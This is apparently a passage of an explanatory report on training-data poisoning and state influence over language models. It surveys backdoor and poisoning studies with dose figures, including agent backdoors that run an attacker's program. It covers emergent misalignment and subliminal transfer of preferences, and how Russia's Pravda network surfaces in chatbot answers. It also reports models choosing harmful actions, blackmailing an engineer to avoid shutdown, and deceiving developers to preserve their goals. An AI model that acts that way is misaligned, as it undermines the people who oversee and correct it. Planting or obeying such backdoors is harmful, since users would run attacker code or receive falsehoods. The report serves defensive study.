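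The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The last two rows of the table apply that figure to datasets outside the experiment.

| Training data | Total tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600-million-parameter model, usual data | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13-billion-parameter model, usual data | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
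| Olmo 3's pretraining mix | 5.9 trillion | 0.000007% |
| The ministry's history corpus | 1 billion | 0.042% |

The poisoned share of the training data was about one-twentieth as large for the largest model as for the smallest model trained on its usual data, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The same amount of poisoned text would fill about three of the 7,500 books in the ministry's corpus.

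The team then tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They continued pretraining a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, rather than their share of the data. The same was true in post-training, when they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

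### Why might a count matter more than a share?

A clean document hardly ever contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no information about what should follow the trigger. Adding a billion clean documents therefore does little to counteract the 250 poisoned ones. A model can gradually forget a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues saw when they continued training on clean data alone. But in their main experiment, the poisoned documents kept appearing until the end of training.

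Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. Charts published by Anthropic fit this explanation. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed roughly 150 to 250.

The argument is weaker for subjects that clean documents also discuss. If an attacker wants a model to call a famous war defensive in every answer, each ordinary history of that war counteracts the poisoned documents, so the attacker would need a substantial share of the text about the war, though not of the whole corpus. For an obscure border war with a few dozen pages online, that share might still be a small number of documents.

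The experiment has other limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn and does fairly little harm. The researchers did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they could not say whether the backdoors would have survived it. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is also more than 20 times as large as the biggest dataset they used. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the dataset at all, since someone who was sure of getting one page in could make that page longer.

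### Attacks without a trigger

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated poisoning the Pile, an open training dataset, by replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation. Such an attack could affect any patient or doctor who asked about the subject of the misinformation. Harmful answers became 4.8% more common, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of AI. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a hospital would not have detected the poisoning by comparing test scores.

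Most mentions of medical terms in the Pile come from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. Outside attackers can't easily add text to those, so they would have to rely mostly on the dataset's web pages. A 0.001% share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be 59 million tokens, about 140 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But Alber and colleagues chose the 0.001% share in advance, so their result doesn't show that an attack on a larger dataset would need the same share.

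Experiments by Graf and colleagues on training models to favour one company over another suggest that adding more poison brings sharply diminishing returns. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens, or about 520,000, made their largest base model, with 1.3 billion parameters, prefer the favoured company 11 percentage points more often. That is not much more poison than in the 250-document experiment. A hundred times as much raised the effect only to 19 points. After clean post-training, an effect of 2 to 3 points remained at every dose, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

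False facts show a similar pattern. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an existing Alibaba model, on documents that supported 40 false facts. The model's belief rate rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

When an attacker only wants to make a model worse in general, the share of poisoned data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the data, the relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law:

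increase ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

Here *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. A simple theory predicts that *a* is 2, because a small share of poison moves the model's parameters a distance proportional to ε, and near the best possible setting the damage grows with the square of that distance. Ten times as much poison would then do a hundred times as much damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues show mathematically that rare but informative examples could cause this. Either way, a few hundred bad documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens would do no noticeable harm to a model's general ability.

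### Harmful behaviour takes more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor would make an agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data.

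The backdoor survived, and in the most successful version, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The rate on a single attempt was 50.9%. With a different trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 10.5%. The agents almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

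Larger models were more vulnerable. In the most successful version, the 32-attempt rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. The 51.9% figure is an average of three training runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so chance matters a lot. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

The 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. When the researchers used only 250, no agent produced the command after post-training. With 2,500, the 32-attempt rate was at most 1.4%. Their documents were about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 2,500 of them held slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250. About the same amount of poisoned text that reliably produced gibberish therefore had almost no effect here. The two experiments differ in the target behaviour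 and in whether the models went through post-training, so it isn't clear which difference made the attack harder.

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden actions by agents, covers 161 runs of a later stage of training on a 4-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

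In experiments on larger models, vulnerability to poisoning doesn't consistently rise or fall with size. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports attempts to plant several kinds of backdoor in models of up to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor meant to make models misclassify text worked on most of them, including the largest, but mostly failed on Llama 3.1 8B. Another, meant to change the sentiment of a model's answers, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. These models came from different families, so something other than size may explain the differences. Developers can't rely on a model's size, or on results from a smaller model, to tell whether it is vulnerable.

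### Clean data can strengthen poison

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data did little to weaken a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor much stronger. Their main experiment relied on the fact that a language model trained on text written by another copy of itself can pick up habits that the text doesn't visibly contain.

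Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. Trained on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt mentioned someone else or no one.

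Longer training on the original lists did not have this effect. After training on 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the model produced German at most 4% of the time. When the team fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the mixture, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is the sum of two weights, one for the task of listing numbers and one for the name:

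tendency = *w*(task) + *w*(name)

Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so these examples alone can't establish which one goes with German. By default, training links German mostly to the task, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the name and have no connection with German, so they push *w*(task) towards zero and leave the name as the only explanation.

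The effect also appeared without the hidden transfer between copies. The team trained the same model on 600 answers that gave outdated bird names, again for a user called Michael. The model then wrote as if it lived in the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. After the researchers added 20,000 answers with bird names still in use, the figure rose to 71.9%.

These experiments all used small models, and the clean examples had to look much like the poisoned ones, because unrelated text weakened the backdoor. Poison can also work without any clean data, as it did in one run with Google's Gemma 3 4B and 100,000 poisoned lists. Pretraining text is so varied that it may often already contain the contrast Clarke and colleagues describe. The finding matters most for a developer who checks a new dataset by training a small model on it alone. That model could behave normally, and the backdoor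 could appear only after the developer combines the dataset with similar material.

### Does this apply to a corpus that a government supplies?

The expired-domain method works only on datasets that consist of web addresses, so a ministry that hands out complete files avoids it. Such a ministry also avoids poison planted in comment sections after the files are made. If it compiles its corpus from web pages, though, poison can still get in before then. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempts reach the corpus, so an outsider would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Someone working inside the ministry, or for the company that scans its books, would only have to add 250 documents once.

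The results about what happens during training apply however the poison got in, because the training program processes a document from a national library the same way as one from a stranger's blog. But the model may see the official document at a different stage. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues spread their poison throughout pretraining, whereas a developer might save an official corpus for midtraining because of its quality. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how well a backdoor would survive in midtraining.

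A government that wants to plant a backdoor in its own corpus can poison far more documents than an outsider can. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts outside attackers, who have to keep their share of the data small to avoid notice, with a dishonest model builder, who can poison as much as they like. A government falls between the two, because it controls every document in its own corpus but none of the developer's other data.

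Even so, a small corpus might not be enough for the more harmful attacks. If every document in the ministry's corpus were poisoned, their share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be well below the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used, though their share of the midtraining mix would be well above it. The Chinese internet regulator's 50-billion-token corpus is large enough for either stage, since about an eighth of it would be 0.1% of the pretraining mix. This comparison is only about size and isn't evidence that the regulator has planted anything.

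A government that only wants its own account of a war to prevail has little use for a trigger, because it can openly fill the corpus with one-sided documents.

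## Can training documents change a model's values?

A corpus can change a model's factual knowledge, its position on one subject, and its judgment of cases the corpus never mentions. Suppose a developer trains a model on the ministry's history corpus. The model may learn the dates of the border war, which adds to its knowledge. It may start calling that war defensive, which changes its position on one subject. Its judgment may also change, making it more likely to excuse invasions in general. It would then answer yes more often than before when a user describes two invented countries and asks whether one was right to attack first.

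Only a change in judgment is value capture in the strong sense. "Values" here means a consistent pattern in the judgments a model gives, not beliefs or feelings. A changed position affects answers about one subject, and an auditor who knows the government's interests can guess which subjects to test. But a change in judgment could affect advice about a strike or a family quarrel, which few users would connect with a history corpus.

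### What would an experiment have to measure?

Most of the evidence on state media concerns positions. For example, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news and tested it with questions about China. Ceron and colleagues compared the documents on each policy issue with a model's answers on the same issue, so their correlation doesn't show whether text about one issue affects answers about another.

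To detect a change in judgment, researchers need two models that differ only in the corpus, and questions on subjects that the corpus doesn't cover. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, use a suitable measure:

Δ = *s*(trained model) − *s*(original model)

Here *s* is the average score of a model's repeated answers to a question, from 0 at one political pole to 1 at the other. If Δ is clearly above or below zero on unrelated subjects, the effect of the training has spread.

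A change in a model's political answers after training is weak evidence that the documents changed its values, because extra training can disturb a model in many ways. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 100 short answers each. One set of answers named favourite sports teams from the American South, and the other named teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first copy to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, both copies shifted in similar ways on several political questions, with stronger support for both gun rights and abortion. The models' explanations were sometimes incoherent. Researchers should therefore predict the direction of the change and include a copy trained on neutral text of the same kind. They should also test general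 ability, since a damaged model gives erratic answers.

The wording of the questions matters too. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes moral questions for a model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of text, all from before 1930. The researchers started with about 420 wordings and kept 12. Each question had to ask for a moral verdict rather than a fact, avoid openly moral words, and make sense both in 1930 and today. Similar rules would help in testing how a state corpus affects a model, because its answer to a question about a real war depends on both its moral judgment and its knowledge of that war.

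### Slanted text on one subject

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of news or Reddit posts. The collections were about equal in size and leaned left, right or neither way. The models then took a questionnaire of 62 political statements that scores social and economic values from −10 to 10. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were small. News moved the same score by only 0.64 on average, and neither more text nor longer training pushed the model to an extreme.

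The researchers also trained the RoBERTa copies on identical labelled examples to recognise hate speech and misinformation. This came closer to testing judgment, because the copies had to classify posts they had never seen. Copies that had read left-leaning text were slightly better at recognising hate speech against Black people, while those that had read right-leaning text tended to be slightly better at recognising it against white people. These gaps were mostly one or two percentage points. Copies were also more likely to miss misinformation from media that shared their leaning. These differences appeared even though the researchers had removed potentially hateful posts from the political collections beforehand.

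In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether a slant spreads from one topic to another. GPT-4 wrote left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics in American politics. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers on a single topic, leaving out any question that touched on the other five. GPT-4 then rated the models' own answers, which gave each model a score from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning).

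After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science. Training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved Llama 2 from roughly neutral to about −0.7 on immigration, although 100 right-leaning ones barely changed its score. The slant still spread when the team mixed 1,000 slanted answers with 52,000 ordinary ones. But these figures probably overstate what users would see. In its template for collecting answers, the team asked for a response with "a distinct political ideology". American opinions on race, guns and science also tend to go together, so a model could get an extreme score just by learning which party's voice to use.

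Graham and colleagues made that explanation less likely by using text that mentioned no parties or politicians. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers written in dry academic prose, with one version leaning right and another left, and checked that the answers were factually defensible. On a 100-point scale, the right-leaning version moved the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, an average of 19 points to the right, and the left-leaning version moved them 17 points to the left. Answers to nonpolitical questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. A set of 50 answers about hiring and workplace disputes, written like a consultant's advice, moved the model almost as far left as the left-leaning economics answers did.

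The researchers think the model infers what kind of person would write such answers and then responds to other questions as that person would. Part of the change looks like simple word association, because models trained on right-leaning economics also chose "right" over "left" and "clockwise" over "counterclockwise" more often in questions about physical directions. The right-leaning model also gave more extreme answers than the original model to prompts designed to draw out hard-left views, so it had partly become more likely to take extreme positions of any kind.

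The same training moved Google's Gemma 3 12B by only 4 points to the right or 9 to the left. The effect also weakened when the team mixed in an equal amount of ordinary data. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning one kept a clear shift in only two of ten subject areas. A history corpus in a normal training mix would be diluted by far more ordinary text than that.

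### Bad code and hidden preferences

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with about 6,000 questions for each subject. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

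*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found that misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on a general test. But only two of 12 open-weight models showed the effect consistently, and both were very large. Where the effect does appear, it varies a lot from one test question to another, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

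A ministry's false account of a famine is also subtly wrong, but it may not have a similar effect, because the models in these experiments learned from answers in the assistant's own voice. A model trained on newspaper articles or textbooks learns what such documents contain, but it may never treat them as examples of how it should answer.

Documents can still influence how a model generalizes from later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and then became misaligned more generally. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not as an agent. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers used documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad behaviour.

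The poisoning experiment with number lists relied on a kind of hidden transfer that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, trained only on those numbers, then named that animal as its favourite more often. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers may also bring up owls when answering everyday questions.

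Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of the model that had been told to love wolves. When they used Qwen's default hidden instructions in both training and testing, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50%. When the instructions in both stages called the model ChatGPT, the share reached 98%. But when they trained the model with the default instructions and tested it without any, the share was only about 13%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters, as developers normally do in pretraining, instead of a small added set.

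Ordinary prose can carry hidden preferences too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for one animal to paraphrase unrelated text. The student model's preference for that animal then rose by up to 19 percentage points. It rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Most such transfer requires the teacher and student to be closely related models, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) covers a variant that also works on unrelated ones. In that variant, researchers use a model to select examples from an existing set of human or machine preferences rather than to write new ones.

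If the ministry had a Qwen model rewrite its scanned archive in clean modern prose, and a company then trained another Qwen model on the result, a hidden preference in the first model could pass to the second without any official intending it. Human-written textbooks can't transmit a model's preferences this way because no model produced their text.

### Pretraining text about AI

The clearest evidence that pretraining documents can change a model's judgment comes from text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their training data contained about AI. Each model's corpus held about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 5.5 billion of those tokens (1%) came from computer-written articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

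The researchers then presented 4,174 situations in which an AI had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The added documents covered 2,671 of these and left out the other 1,503. The table shows the share of harmful choices before post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
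|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The other situations are the better test of judgment. Documents about well-behaved AI greatly reduced harmful choices there, while documents about badly behaved AI made no difference. The improvement lasted after the models went through identical post-training. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one given documents about well-behaved AI chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text.

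The team got most of the benefit by adding 500 million tokens only in midtraining, where they made up about 1% of the data. The ministry's corpus would make up the same share of Olmo 3's midtraining mix. Documents about badly behaved AI also had a more lasting effect when the team added them late, raising the rate of harmful choices even after post-training.

A state corpus may have much less influence than these documents did. The documents described how AI assistants act, and the researchers then tested the model in that role. A history of a border war contains no such descriptions. The tests were also simple choices between two options, and the researchers could not afford to train each model several times to check whether differences were due to chance.

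A model trained on only one kind of text has no competing examples. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained small models entirely on Polish texts from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spread drunkenness, a stock antisemitic figure of the time. A larger model, given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, wrote a birth notice. The prejudice came from the corpus, but the prompt still affected whether it appeared. A government's corpus will almost never be the only text a model is trained on.

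### Why do some lessons spread and others stay narrow?

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To reduce this behavior, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

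They then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these reduced the rate to about 1%, although the test required the model to act for itself rather than give advice. It took about 85 million tokens of test-like examples to match that. The model trained on advice also behaved better on a broader automated assessment, on which the test-like training had not reduced misbehaviour. The quality of the explanations seems to have been essential, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

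Documents worked as well as conversations. Training a model on a large set of texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one test. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of such training lasted through later training with rewards. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than giving examples alone, though they don't fully understand why.

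Models also showed signs of tying what they learned to the character of Claude. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a different name. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Other lessons carried over poorly to new situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there, but it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training.

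### What could a government corpus do?

A government corpus can add knowledge that models need. If it holds most of the available text on a subject, its omissions can also leave gaps in what the model knows. Both effects can occur whether or not the corpus agrees with the rest of the model's training.

Government-supplied documents are likely to change a model's position on subjects that little else in the training data covers, such as an obscure border war or politics in a language with few independent newspapers. Post-training could then hide or reinforce the change, depending on which answers the developer wants.

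Training on a state corpus could change a model's judgment, but there is no direct evidence that it has. A change would be most likely if the corpus made up a large share of the data late in training, had a consistent outlook, and explained why some conduct is right. School textbooks on civic duty fit that description better than a national archive, which contains the writing of people who disagreed with one another. A list of approved answers would probably have the least effect beyond the questions it covers, judging by how little Anthropic gained from examples of good behaviour without reasons.

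Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were far more likely to help with political activity in invented places than in China, so the official restrictions seem mostly limited to China. But the models' refusals probably come more from post-training than from training documents.

Researchers could settle much of this by training the same model with and without a real state corpus, such as WanJuan, which anyone can download. A third version should include an equal amount of Chinese text on similar subjects from sources with no official line, and all three should get the same post-training. Waight and colleagues considered such a comparison too expensive for large models, but Tice and colleagues ran a similar one on smaller models, using about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours per run.

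The questions should cover moral and political cases that the corpus never mentions. One question might describe a mayor in an invented country who closes a newspaper for exaggerating flood damage, and ask whether the mayor acted well. If WanJuan changed the model's answers about Taiwan but not about the mayor, it would have changed only the model's position on Taiwan. If the model also became more willing to defend the mayor, and the version trained on the other Chinese text did not, that would be direct evidence of value capture in the strong sense.

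## Are states planting text to reach other countries' chatbots?

Several governments publish or pay for text that seems to be aimed at foreign chatbots, and chatbots have repeated some of it. Nearly all the evidence concerns what chatbots find through search rather than what they learned in training. A link to a propaganda site in a chatbot's answer shows that its search tool found the site, not that anyone poisoned the model's training data, though news reports often confuse the two.

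### Russia's Pravda network

The best-known case is Pravda, a network of websites that carry no original reporting. They copy articles from Russian state outlets such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram, then publish machine translations of them. The network shares its name, which means "truth", with the main Soviet newspaper. VIGINUM, a French government agency that investigates foreign influence campaigns, exposed it in February 2024. *The Pravda Network*, an online tracker from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, connects it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

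The figure usually given for the network's output in 2024, 3.6 million articles, is an estimate of its yearly rate in early 2025. It comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, an American group that studies disinformation. Its researchers identified 97 distinct sites, most of them aimed at a country or a language, and picked ten at random. They counted an average of 213 articles per site in 48 hours, then scaled that up to the whole network and a full year. The estimate is probably too low, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. CheckFirst, a company that tracks the network, has since collected more than 15 million articles from 88 sites in 47 languages.

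### Are AI models the audience?

The American Sunlight Project thinks Pravda's operators write mainly for machines, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". Hardly anyone reads the sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the typical Telegram channel in the network had eight subscribers. The pages have no search function and often scroll badly, yet the operators optimised them for search engines and provided a directory that helps crawlers collect every page.

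This evidence also fits other explanations. The American Sunlight Project itself suggests that the operators may want to saturate the web, or to have people see the same story in several places. They also opened accounts on Telegram, X and Bluesky, which makes more sense if they wanted human readers. Many ordinary news sites also have page directories and optimise for search engines. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) adds that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so a contractor might produce millions of pages that reach nobody.

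Researchers also disagree about the network's age. The American Sunlight Project dates it to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, and treats the timing as evidence that it targets chatbots. *Link by link* (2025), by ISD, a British group that studies extremism, puts the network's launch in 2014, perhaps because the report includes older sites.

The most direct statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI" (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) also quotes him complaining that existing models had learned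 from Western media and calling for AI to be trained "from the Russian perspective", which could mean building Russian models as well as influencing foreign ones. His talk shows that Russian officials had heard the idea, but not that Pravda's operators were acting on it.

### Why did two audits disagree?

Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false claims online. In March 2025 they reported how ten chatbots responded to false claims from the Pravda network. They used 15 claims, according to the German broadcaster DW. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

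NewsGuard wrote that Pravda was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza reported this under the headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but NewsGuard's audit had not measured whether Pravda's text was in the training data.

In April 2025 Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions. They put each question to each chatbot in four separate sessions in Britain and four in Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The table divides the answers by type of question.

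| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | Whether Ukraine's Azov fighters burned an effigy of Trump | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure details from Pravda stories | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The choice of questions explains much of the difference between the audits. NewsGuard asked only about claims that Pravda had spread, and Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. Their own audit used yes-or-no questions, three of which were about famous claims that journalists had debunked many times.

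However, the subjects of the questions cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate for those questions would have been only 13%. The rest of the difference must come from the wording, the scoring, the choice of chatbots or changes to them between the tests. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim even though those answers had flagged it as disinformation.

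NewsGuard's own results also changed a lot between March and May. Its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time in May, including cases where they gave no answer. The closest figure for March, which combines false and inconclusive answers, is about 52%. The chatbots may have improved, or the May claims may have been easier. Neither team sampled the questions people normally ask, so neither result measures how often an ordinary user gets Russian propaganda.

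Alyukov and colleagues argue that Pravda sites appear in chatbots' answers because of data voids, subjects with so few reliable sources that a search returns mostly what interested parties have published. If Pravda had groomed the models, they argue, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, but they appeared only for obscure ones. This is good evidence about retrieval, but data voids and deliberate planting can both contribute, because a network that republishes everything will sometimes be the only source for a detail.

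The test also provides little evidence about training data, since a chatbot cites pages it has just looked up. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, but it never cited Pravda. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or guessed.

There is a better reason to doubt that the models had been trained on Pravda's text by then. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found only 37 articles from the network's English site in the whole Common Crawl archive in November 2024. The models that the two teams tested the following spring could have learned very little from the site through Common Crawl, although AI companies also run their own crawlers.

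### When only one side has published

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief published in October, tested two models with web search on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures do not measure ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects with thin coverage, known as data voids. They also do not measure effects on training, because the brief tested only retrieval.

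The answers counted as "repeating" a claim varied widely. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral said yes in one test. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's claim but added that it had found no independent confirmation. When Mistral repeated a claim, it stated it as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. That is about a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's, which is still a poor result.

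Mistral's answers were also inconsistent when the researchers asked about Volnoye eight times, ranging from denying that there was any evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. A single test of a chatbot can therefore mislead in either direction.

The researchers then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the claims about as often either way, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. The sample is small, but one explanation is that the same claims also reached Claude through other sites.

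Sanctions have not kept such sources out of chatbots' answers either. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported that researchers had found chatbots citing an outlet under EU sanctions. These citations are also evidence of retrieval.

Breaking news also creates data voids. On 20 October 2026 a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. It had more than 850,000 views in its first day. Independent researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar false story about Tim Walz, Minnesota's governor, before the 2024 election. In NewsGuard's tests, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation by the next morning, according to Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*,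 published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

The chatbots almost certainly found the story through search, because a developer could not have collected the text and trained a new model on it overnight, though Brandt writes that the models "absorbed" it. AI Overview supported the accusation with links to pages that did not mention it, so a chatbot's citations do not always show where it got a claim. Brandt considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or benefited from them by accident.

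### How much has reached training data?

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* is one of the few investigations to look at training data directly. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from Pravda's English site. A monthly crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had been in one crawl, they would have made up 0.002% of it.

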